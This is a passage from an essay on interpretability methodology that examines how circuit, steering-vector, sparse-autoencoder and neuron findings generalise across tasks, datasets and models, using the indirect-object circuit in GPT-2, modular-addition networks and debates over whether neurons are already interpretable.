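where AI⁺ is the model after a developer has used ξ to change it, and H⁺ is the person after studying ξ. In one of the human studies they adapted, 70 healthcare professionals used explanations to edit a classifier's training data. The score was the classifier's accuracy after retraining, which doesn't depend on whether the professionals became any better at medicine.

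The objection is right that teachability isn't a general requirement for interpretability. Claims about what a latent responds to, or what happens when researchers remove it, can be true even if the concept can't be taught. Teachability is necessary when the claim involves a learner, as when researchers say that a model has knowledge people could acquire, or that a label lets an auditor recognise what a latent detects. The test should use the same kind of learner as the claim. Teaching a concept to a student network is enough to show that networks can learn it, but not that grandmasters can.

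For latent 4,217, researchers could give two groups of auditors the same number of example texts, but give only one group the label "flattery". Both groups would then predict which new texts, including some enthusiastic restaurant reviews, activate the latent. If the group with the label predicted more accurately, that would be evidence that the label communicates something about the latent.

If the label didn't help, the problem might be the label rather than the concept. The auditors might do better with a longer description or a few well-chosen contrasts. Failed teaching is strong evidence against teachability only if researchers have tried several good methods, with enough learners and test cases to detect an improvement.

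## Generalising from one task or dataset

A label that helped the auditors with customer-service chats might still fail on love letters or job applications. Researchers generalise from one task or dataset when they find a mechanism on one set of inputs and describe it as the way the model handles a whole ability. BERT's neuron 221 illustrates this problem for labels, and lie detectors that fail on new kinds of lie illustrate it for probes.

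How much a failure matters depends on what changed:

- **A new sample** contains other inputs of the same kind, such as different sentences from the same templates. If the finding changes, it was partly sampling noise.
- **A rewording** poses the same problem in another form, for example in another language or after different instructions. If the finding fails here, it describes how the model handles one format.
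- **A different task** requires a different ability. Nobody should expect a mechanism for choosing between names to do arithmetic as well, so a failure here counts only against a claim that covered both.

Studying a narrow task is legitimate as long as the claim stays equally narrow.

### A circuit for choosing a name

The sentence about Mary and John in the dispute over patching comes from the best-known circuit study of a language model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, asked how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They call the task indirect object identification, because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". A simple procedure solves it:

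1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this procedure. Some heads detect that "John" is repeated, others use this to turn attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

They measured performance by the difference between the scores (logits) the model gives the right and wrong names. GPT-2 Small's difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. To test the circuit alone, they replaced the output of everything outside it with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit's average difference was then 87% of the full model's. Researchers who study circuits call this percentage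 the circuit's faithfulness.

All the sentences came from 15 templates in which only one name was repeated. Wang and colleagues predicted from the circuit that mentioning Mary again would confuse the model, and tested this by adding a sentence that did so. GPT-2 then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect (0.4%). The correct prediction is good evidence that the model relies on detecting repeats. But with both names repeated, the three-step procedure would remove both and have nothing left to output, while GPT-2 still preferred the right name about three-quarters of the time.

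### When both names repeat

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined this discrepancy. They ran the original circuit on sentences that mention Mary two or three times and compared its score with the full model's:

| Sentence | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90 |
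| Mary twice, John twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259 |

The circuit scored higher than the model it came from on sentences that its supposed procedure can't solve. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test, which replaces everything outside the circuit and so cuts most words off from the heads that detect repeats. Only the second "John" stays connected to them, so they always mark John as the repeated name, which in effect gives the circuit the answer. This couldn't be noticed on the original sentences, because John was the only repeated name in them.

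Nainani and colleagues then looked for new circuits that explain how the model handles the longer sentences. These used all 26 heads and 110 connections of the original, plus 10 connections for each extra mention of Mary, and their faithfulness was between 76% and 80%. The heads therefore generalised well, though only to sentences with one or two short additions, and the three-step description of what they do did not generalise. They found part of a replacement description. The model does better when Mary's name comes before John's, and one early head attends mainly to whichever name came first. They left the rest to later work.

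### Changing the test instead of the sentences

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the original sentences and circuit but varied how they measured faithfulness. The score rose substantially when they replaced individual connections between components rather than a component's whole output. It fell when they replaced activations at every word instead of only at the positions the circuit leaves out, and when they took the replacement values from a single three-name sentence instead of an average over many. In the version they think best matches the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%.

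Even the order of the arithmetic affects a circuit's measured faithfulness. Suppose the full model scores 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit scores 3 and 2. If we average the scores before dividing, the circuit's faithfulness is 2.5/2.5, or 100%. If we calculate a percentage for each sentence and then average, it is (75% + 200%)/2, or 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower figure for their circuit too.

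The averages also hid large differences between sentences. Faithfulness was consistently higher for one order of the names than for the other. The middle half of the individual scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. These outliers probably come from sentences where the full model scored the two names almost equally, so that the calculation divides by a number close to zero. The spread in the middle half is harder to explain this way, so the circuit matches GPT-2 on average but not on many individual sentences.

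Miller and colleagues don't think any one of these tests is always right, because each gives the circuit a slightly different task. The sentences with three unrelated names all need a name as the next word. Averaging activations over them preserves that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Replacing activations with zero removes the information, so the circuit must also include the parts of the model that supply it. A figure such as 87% therefore depends on the circuit, the set of sentences and the method of replacement.

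### How much circuits vary from sample to sample

Finding the original circuit took a lot of manual work. Researchers now often use software that searches for circuits automatically, which makes it practical to repeat a search many times. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated automatic searches on GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 1B and a version of that Llama model trained to follow instructions. The three tasks were the one with two names, choosing a verb form that agrees with a singular or plural noun, and completing a range of years with a year later than the first.

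Their main method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate how much patching each connection would change the output. It averages these estimates over a dataset and keeps the connections with the largest effects. The researchers used the Jaccard index to measure overlap between the resulting circuits, as in the genomics comparison, but counted shared connections instead of shared letters.

If two circuits have ten connections each and share eight, they have twelve different connections between them, and the index is 8/12, or 0.67. The index falls quickly as the overlap shrinks, and two circuits of equal size that share half their connections score only 0.33.

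They also measured each circuit's error, the share of prompts on which it gives a different answer from the full model. To imitate sampling noise, they made 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset. A bootstrap resample draws as many prompts as the dataset contains, putting each one back before the next draw, so some prompts appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. In other experiments they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts. The paper gives these results, with no figures for GPT-2 Small on the years task and no paraphrases for the verb task:

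| Task | Model | Overlap, resampled | Overlap, new data | Overlap, paraphrased | Error, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Years | Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Names | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Names | Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Names | GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Verbs | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 |
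| Verbs | Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 |
| Verbs | GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 |

The average overlap was 0.56 under resampling, 0.79 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. The average errors were 0.44, 0.30 and 0.15 respectively. The error for paraphrases is low partly because that experiment left out the verb task, on which the Llama circuits did very badly. On the five combinations that all three experiments cover, the errors were 0.38 under resampling, 0.16 for new datasets and 0.15 for paraphrases.

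Méloux and colleagues conclude that individual connections fluctuate with the sample, while the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in the prompts. But a newly generated dataset also has sampling noise, so circuits from new datasets should vary at least as much as circuits from resamples of one dataset. Instead they varied much less, and for Llama on the names task the error also dropped, from 0.66 to 0.15. The experiments probably differ in something besides the sample, perhaps the number of distinct prompts, so I wouldn't conclude from this that rewording is harmless.

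Some of these circuits were also too inaccurate to publish. A circuit with an error of 0.66 gives a different answer from the model on about two prompts out of three, so its instability matters little. GPT-2's circuits for verbs had low error and were identical in every resample. The years task is more troubling, because the Llama circuits matched the model on 79% of prompts but overlapped by only 0.33–0.42.

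Part of the variation comes from the model. For each prompt, Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 Small. The effect's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean, so a connection that matters a lot for one sentence may matter much less for another. With the faster gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

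The search settings also affected the resulting circuit. On the years task, the study tried seven configurations on Llama Instruct and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. The other six had overlaps with it of between 0.09 and 0.57, yet six of the seven circuits had almost the same error, 0.19 or 0.20. The study covers one family of search methods and three simple tasks, and its overlap index gives every connection equal weight, regardless of importance.

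### Steering that reverses

A steering vector can also depend on the inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality or attitudes. For each question *x*, one option *y*⁺ shows the target behaviour and the other, *y*⁻, doesn't. The vector is the average difference between the activations on the two options:

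*v* = average of [*a*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *a*(*x*, *y*⁻)]

They added multiples of *v* from −1.5 to 1.5 to the activations of two chat models and plotted how strongly each model preferred *y*⁺ at each multiple. The slope of the best-fitting line measures how well steering works, and a negative slope means steering pushes the model the wrong way.

Every behaviour had some questions with negative slopes, and for several behaviours almost half the questions did. Some of the variation was unrelated to the behaviour. On some datasets, for example, the vector worked better when the target option was labelled B than when it was labelled A, even though Tan and colleagues had assigned the letters at random when they built the vector.

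Steering vectors often still worked when the instructions changed. The researchers added text that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and the behaviours that had been easy to steer mostly remained so (a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama 2 7B and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5 14B). On average the effect was weaker, and vectors tended to transfer less well between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved differently. This matters because people usually steer a model to make it do something it wouldn't otherwise do.

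*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) looked for the cause of unreliable steering in 36 datasets of the same kind. Steering was more reliable when the differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions, which researchers can check before steering. When their directions vary widely, the average may not represent any single thing. Braun also built vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors for a given behaviour pointed in distinct directions but worked about equally well, so a vector that steers successfully isn't necessarily the only direction for that behaviour.

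### A living room in French

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers trained on a few sparse autoencoder latents from Gemma 2 9B often generalised worse than ordinary probes trained on the full activations. They compared the two on eight datasets after changing the test inputs, for instance by translating them or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Latents might have been expected to generalise better, because a latent that stands for a concept should respond to it in any setting.

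One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. The latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all, and it responded more to the English phrase than to any of 15 translations. The description was accurate for the texts it was based on, but it should have specified English.

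Another possible explanation is that the classifiers relied on irrelevant latents that happened to predict the answer in training. To test this, the researchers had a language model rank eight latents by relevance and kept only the most relevant. This raised the AUROC on the changed inputs by 0.024 for the living-room task and 0.052 for another. These gains were far smaller than the drop caused by changing the inputs, because the relevant latents themselves had failed to generalise.

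The company Goodfire has argued that individual neurons in language models are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. Replying in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts this conclusion rests on and suggests trying gibberish, patterns invented for the test, and prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. The post has no results of its own, so it identifies a gap in the evidence without showing that the claim is false.

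### Chess from an unfamiliar starting position

The concepts that Schut and colleagues taught to grandmasters came from ordinary chess. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) asked whether probes for chess concepts also work in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, so that memorised openings are useless but the rules of strategy still apply.

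One study examined a network with 270 million parameters that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level and Chess960 much less well. The researchers trained three kinds of probe for six concepts, such as control of the centre, on ordinary positions and tested them on 240 Chess960 positions labelled by strong players. With the most accurate kind of probe, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away) and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre.

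The paper's abstract gives the drop as 10–20%, but its results table shows smaller drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across the 18 combinations of probe and concept, averaging 7.6. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than abstract understanding. That goes further than the evidence, because probes they trained on Chess960 positions did no better overall on other Chess960 positions. Probes learning something specific to ordinary chess therefore doesn't fully explain the drop. The new positions may be harder to classify, or 240 may be too few to train on. The network may also represent these concepts less clearly in positions unlike those it trained on, which would support a weaker version of the conclusion.

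### Parts that several tasks share

Some mechanisms carry over to other tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo et al., 2023) compared the names task with one in which a model has to give the colour of one of several objects it has just read about. Both tasks require choosing one item from a list and ignoring the others. In GPT-2 Medium, the two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads, and interventions indicated that these heads had largely the same functions in both. This overlap is much better evidence of a general mechanism than more examples from the names task would be.

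Overlap alone is weaker evidence, because it depends on how finely researchers divide the network. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that tasks share components much more than they share the connections between those components.

 

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found the same pattern at a finer scale. Circuits made of whole components overlapped heavily between any two tasks, and in the Gemma 2 models one search method returned identical circuits for the names task and a logic task. When the circuits were made of individual neurons, the overlap never exceeded 0.19, except between two closely related sets of science questions. A circuit that is the same for choosing names and for logic probably consists of parts that the model uses for almost everything.

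A more direct test is to run one task's circuit on the other task. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) does this by keeping only the connections in the circuit for task B, running the model on task A, and dividing the result by what A's own circuit achieves:

transfer from B to A = *F*(*A*, *B*) / *F*(*A*, *A*)

Here *F*(*A*, *B*) is the faithfulness of B's circuit on task A. Two circuits that share few connections could still score well, and two that share many could score badly if the connections they don't share are essential.

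Even when a finding transfers between tasks, the reason may be a feature the tasks share other than the one being studied. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found partial reuse of attention heads between symbolic and natural-language versions of a problem. Both versions required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads may handle the answer rather than the reasoning. The paper also reviews earlier studies and concludes that "neither reuse nor failure should be presumed" in a new setting.

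### Two circuits or one redundant mechanism

Defenders of circuits can reply that two different circuits for the same task needn't contradict each other. Each may have captured one of two routes to the answer, as in the tiny network whose two nodes both copied the input. Wang and colleagues had already found that when they disabled all the heads that normally copy the name to the output, the score fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

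The results for the years task fit this reply, since circuits with little in common had nearly equal error. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) likewise attributes the lower overlap in larger models to many equivalent pathways. The circuits for the years task also show signs of a common core. Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits for this task in GPT-2 Small while varying the data and settings together. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections ever appeared in a circuit, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

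However, redundancy doesn't explain circuits that fail to reproduce the model's answers, and noise in the estimates could also produce different circuits with similar scores. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

An experiment could test whether circuits A and B are alternative routes or differ only because of noise. If they are alternative routes, disabling either the connections found only in A or those found only in B should do little harm, but disabling both sets should do much more damage than the two separate effects added together. If the differences are noise, disabling both sets should also do little harm.

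Wang and colleagues proposed a related test called completeness. They remove the same heads from the circuit and the full model and check that the two scores stay close. A circuit that contains only one of the model's two routes to the answer fails, because removing that route disables the circuit but not the model. Their circuit passed when they removed heads at random or one functional group at a time. When they searched for the most damaging sets of heads, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. The circuit therefore leaves out something that GPT-2 can use to find the right name, even on the sentences it was built for.

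## Generalising from one model

The circuit for choosing a name comes from GPT-2 Small, a single network that OpenAI trained once. Most of the experiments supporting or challenging the circuit used the same network. Treating it as an account of how language models in general complete such sentences means generalising to networks that those studies did not examine.

Studying one model is a sensible way to start, and it is enough if the claim is about that model. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a particular model flatters its users does not need to study others. But it is a mistake to present a finding from one model as a fact about language models in general.

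Testing a finding on other trained networks checks different claims depending on how the networks differ. Retraining with a new random seed changes only the starting weights and usually the order of the training examples, so a finding that disappears was an accident of one run. Changing the architecture tests whether the finding depends on the design, changing the size tests whether it depends on the network's capacity, and changing the training data tests whether it came from the examples. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, usually adjusts an already trained network, so we would expect more findings to survive. A circuit that appears in twenty seeds of a small model could still be absent from a large one.

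### What a few successes establish

Suppose a claim fails in a fraction *f* of all models of some kind. If researchers pick *n* of these models at random, the probability that the claim holds in all of them is (1 − *f*)<sup>n</sup>. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with *n* successes at the 95% level is the one that makes this probability 5%:

*f* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

| Models tested, all successful | Upper bound on the failure rate |
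|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

Confirming a claim in one model rules out very little, because a claim that fails in 95% of models still holds in one in twenty. A single failure is much more informative, since it shows that the claim doesn't hold in every model.

The bounds assume independent random draws, which researchers rarely have. They usually test models that are free to download, and many of these share an architecture, share much of their training text or even descend from the same model. If ten models belong to three families whose members always agree, the researchers have three draws rather than ten, and the bound is 63% instead of 26%. If the researchers looked through several models and wrote about the one where the pattern was clearest, that model shouldn't count as a draw.

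Runs that differ only in their seed are the exception, because they are independent draws from the models that one training procedure could produce. For a small network, 59 such runs may take little time, but they support a claim only about that procedure.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Small networks that do arithmetic are useful for studying this problem because researchers can train hundreds of them and know the right answers. A popular task is modular addition, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *p*. On a clock face, *p* is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1.

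Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer (the architecture behind most language models) does this. The network places each number on a circle, representing *a* as

(cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*

and *k* is a whole number that sets the spacing. It then adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates, using the identity cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb* and the matching one for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* the score

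cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

which is highest when *c* is the right answer. The network does this on several circles with different spacings at once. Ablation experiments supported the account, and it became a standard example of successful reverse engineering.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this procedure the clock and looked for it in similar networks. They trained one network with ordinary attention, where the input affects how much each position draws on the others, and another with constant attention weights. Multiplying coordinates relies on input-dependent attention, so the second network had to use a different method.

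The network used a procedure called the pizza. It places the numbers on a circle as before, but takes the midpoint between the two. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line, or slice of the pizza, the midpoint is on. On a clock face with angles measured from 0, the numbers 10 and 3 lie at 300° and 90°, and their midpoint is in the direction 15°. Doubling that gives 30°, the position of 1. The pair 0 and 1 also adds up to 1, and its midpoint is in the same direction but further out. The network can double an angle without multiplying, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t* and its other layers can easily compute absolute values.

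The pizza gives each answer the score

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The factor is 0.97 for 0 and 1, 0.26 for 10 and 3, and zero for 1 and 7, which are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of any opposite pair is the centre of the circle, so the procedure gives the same scores for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8.

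Zhong and colleagues used that weakness to tell the two procedures apart. With *p* = 59, they kept only one circle of the constant-attention network's embeddings. Its accuracy dropped to 32.8%, and it failed on pairs a particular distance apart. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. With three circles, the network was 91.4% accurate, because numbers that are opposite on one circle aren't opposite on the others. The network with ordinary attention was 100% accurate with three circles.

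Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with attention between these two extremes. The more ordinary attention a network had, the more likely it was to learn the clock rather than the pizza. The changeover from pizza to clock came at a higher level of attention in wider networks, so width alone could determine which procedure a network learned. Some networks may have used both, with a clock on some circles and a pizza on others.

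Many networks learned neither in a recognisable form. Of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy on held-out sums, only 34.31% had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles. For networks with two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. These percentages depend on the mixture of designs that Zhong and colleagues trained, so they don't measure how often an ordinary transformer would learn a circle. Still, such exceptions are easy to overlook. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, and cites Zhong and colleagues among seven examples.

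### One scheme or two

Nanda, Chan and colleagues' description of their own network still holds, but not all networks add this way. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) partly revive the general claim at a more abstract level in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, where they argue that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention all follow one scheme.

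The scheme resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. McCracken and colleagues find that neurons in these networks do a looser version of this. Each neuron's activity rises and falls in a regular wave as the numbers increase, so it is active for a set of answers that are neighbours once the numbers are rearranged by the wave's step size. Neurons with other frequencies are active for other sets. The right answer belongs to all of these sets, so it gets the highest total score. After the rearrangement, neurons from a clock network, a pizza network and a network without attention look much the same.

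A description can always be made abstract enough to fit every network. "It adds the numbers and takes the remainder" is true of any network that gets the answers right, but it doesn't explain how the network does so. McCracken and colleagues' scheme avoids this problem because it makes a prediction that could have been false. They proved that the number of frequencies a network needs for a comfortable margin between right and wrong answers grows only with the logarithm of *p*. When they varied *p*, clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all followed that curve closely. The design still matters, though, because networks with one hidden layer and no trained embeddings learn about *p*/2 frequencies, far more than the others.

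*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with several of the same authors, makes a stronger claim. It compares hundreds of circuits, treating all the neurons that share a representation as one object, and concludes that constant and ordinary attention lead to the same algorithm with geometrically equivalent representations.

How much of the disagreement is real depends on the question. McCracken and colleagues accept that clocks and pizzas compute their features very differently, much as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures. That difference doesn't matter for predicting how many frequencies a new network will learn, but it does for predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong, because a pizza reduced to one circle fails on opposite pairs and a clock doesn't. Researchers who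 claim that these networks use the same algorithm therefore need to specify the level at which they are the same.

### Group multiplication

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of things that can be combined according to a few rules. Another is the set of all ways to reorder a list, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks solve every such task with a generalised clock, which represents each element as a matrix and multiplies the matrices, just as the clock combines rotations. Even if this is right, they found mixed evidence for universality, because each network used a few of the possible sets of matrices and the choice varied between runs.

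Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks on reorderings of five and six items and reached a different conclusion. They found circuits built on cosets, which are sets of related elements. For example, one coset contains every reordering that moves the third item to first place. A network that detects enough facts of this kind about the result can identify the reordering without multiplying matrices. McCracken and colleagues say the training conditions were identical to those in the earlier study and treat the result as refuting the proposed universal algorithm.

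Studying more models wouldn't necessarily have prevented this. The clock and the pizza were accurate descriptions of different networks, but here two teams described the same kind of network differently. If the first description was wrong, it was wrong for every network it was applied to, and finding it again across a hundred seeds would only have repeated the error. McCracken and colleagues suggest that cosets may connect the two tasks after all, because the sets that neurons respond to in modular addition are a looser version of cosets. They offer a single scheme for all groups as a conjecture to be tested.

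### Changing only the seed

Retraining a language model is expensive, but a few teams have released several copies of a model that differ only in their random seed. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compared neurons across five such copies by recording their activations on 100 million tokens. Only 1–5% of neurons were universal, meaning they consistently activated on the same inputs as some neuron in the other copies. Many of these had a clear interpretation.

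A claim about one neuron in GPT-2 is therefore unlikely to apply to a separately trained copy, even though the two copies behave much alike. Both copies could still contain the same information, but a property that a single neuron represents in one may lie along a direction across many neurons in the other, where a search for matching neurons would miss it.

Latent 4,217 also depends on the seed of the autoencoder, not just the seed of M. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same language model and data, changing only the autoencoder's seed. With a dictionary of about 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared between seeds, though the proportion depended on the autoencoder's design. A latent that doesn't reappear may still describe something real in the model, since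 two dictionaries can each capture part of a larger set of features. But a researcher who says that M has a flattery latent should at least train a second dictionary on M and look for the latent there before moving on to other models.

### The neuron for cats and cars

The most influential generalisation from a single model in interpretability came from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier from Google that researchers used much as biologists use fruit flies. One neuron, 4e:55, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost no neurons in the last layer seemed to make sense. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) also described a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. These examples helped persuade researchers that networks with too few neurons pack unrelated concepts together, as the superposition hypothesis predicts, and that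 they have to untangle a network before they can study it.

Nick Cammarata, who helped find the car-and-dog circuit and now works at Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that he and others had misread the evidence. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he calls this a "working hypothesis". He writes that the circuit was the only one of its kind that he and his colleagues published and the only one he ever saw.

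He now thinks neuron 4e:55 detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) reports that fox faces and rising flames or jets of water also activate it, while soft, round shapes suppress it. Similarly, according to 高's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), the supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera. The training images included far more dogs than cars, so when researchers generated an image to activate one of these neurons as strongly as possible, the procedure drifted towards dogs.

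Cammarata also blames the design of InceptionV1. He retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with later improvements that help deep layers learn, and reports that 99–100% of neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret. DeepTech深科技 identifies the newer design as ConvNeXt, which has connections that carry a signal past a layer unchanged. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes gave similar results. A single neuron covered many kinds of car in smaller networks, while different neurons covered different kinds in larger ones.

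One experiment reduced one of InceptionV1's early layers from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. One neuron replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others covered circles, whereas under superposition we would expect neurons that mix unrelated things. This is a severe test of what happens when a layer has too few neurons, but curves and circles are already related. An equally severe reduction in a late layer, where the concepts are whole objects, would be more informative.

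Cammarata's general explanation is that neurons grow by small, reasonable steps, a process he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think they were unrelated concepts.

### Is the new case selected too?

The two reinterpreted examples are well chosen because they are the ones researchers had used to support superposition. If Cammarata is right about them, they are no longer evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, but they can't show that other neurons are free of it. He also based the new labels on images he had already seen, and "V shape" is broad enough to fit many pictures. A better test of that label would use new images, including V-shaped objects that look nothing like cats or cars, and cats photographed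 so that no V is visible.

Some of his other evidence doesn't depend on striking cases. The 99–100% figure covers a whole layer. When he retrained the original InceptionV1 design, the late layers were again confusing. He also avoided cherry-picking by deliberately following the least legible neurons he could find, since these were the most likely to count against his claim. They turned out to have spread into neighbouring concepts.

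However, both the network and the tools changed between the old and new figures for the last layer. Better tools alone reportedly made the original network considerably easier to interpret. To find out how much the new design contributed, we would need to apply the same tools and the same definition of "easy to interpret" to both networks, preferably with judges who don't know which network they are looking at.

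Cammarata's evidence on language models is more preliminary. In the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity, counted separately) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Differences in the models, tools or definitions could explain much of the gap. Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations he includes and on what he treats as one thing, and he offers it only as a rough guide.

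A test on 200 randomly chosen neurons addresses selection more directly. AI agents used a description of each neuron to write texts that should activate it and similar texts that shouldn't. DeepTech深科技 reports that 76% of the texts that should activate a neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the similar texts. The difference is large, and the similar texts are a harder test than random text. But the 76% excludes descriptions that the team couldn't properly evaluate, and it doesn't measure what else a neuron responds to beyond its description.

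MIT Technology Review asked other researchers about the essay, and *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises their replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

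Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right. Labels describe when neurons are active, and someone could have a good label for every neuron without knowing how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Potts's objection is harder to answer from the essay alone, because the essay's main numbers for language models come from audits that Cammarata calls preliminary.

### Retests on other models

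In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. When they kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's average prediction error (its loss) rose by only 2.9%. They concluded that neurons are already sparse (only a few matter at a time), although they also found some neurons with several unrelated roles.

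Within three weeks, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, had run a version of this test on 23 open models. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose in every family:

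| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

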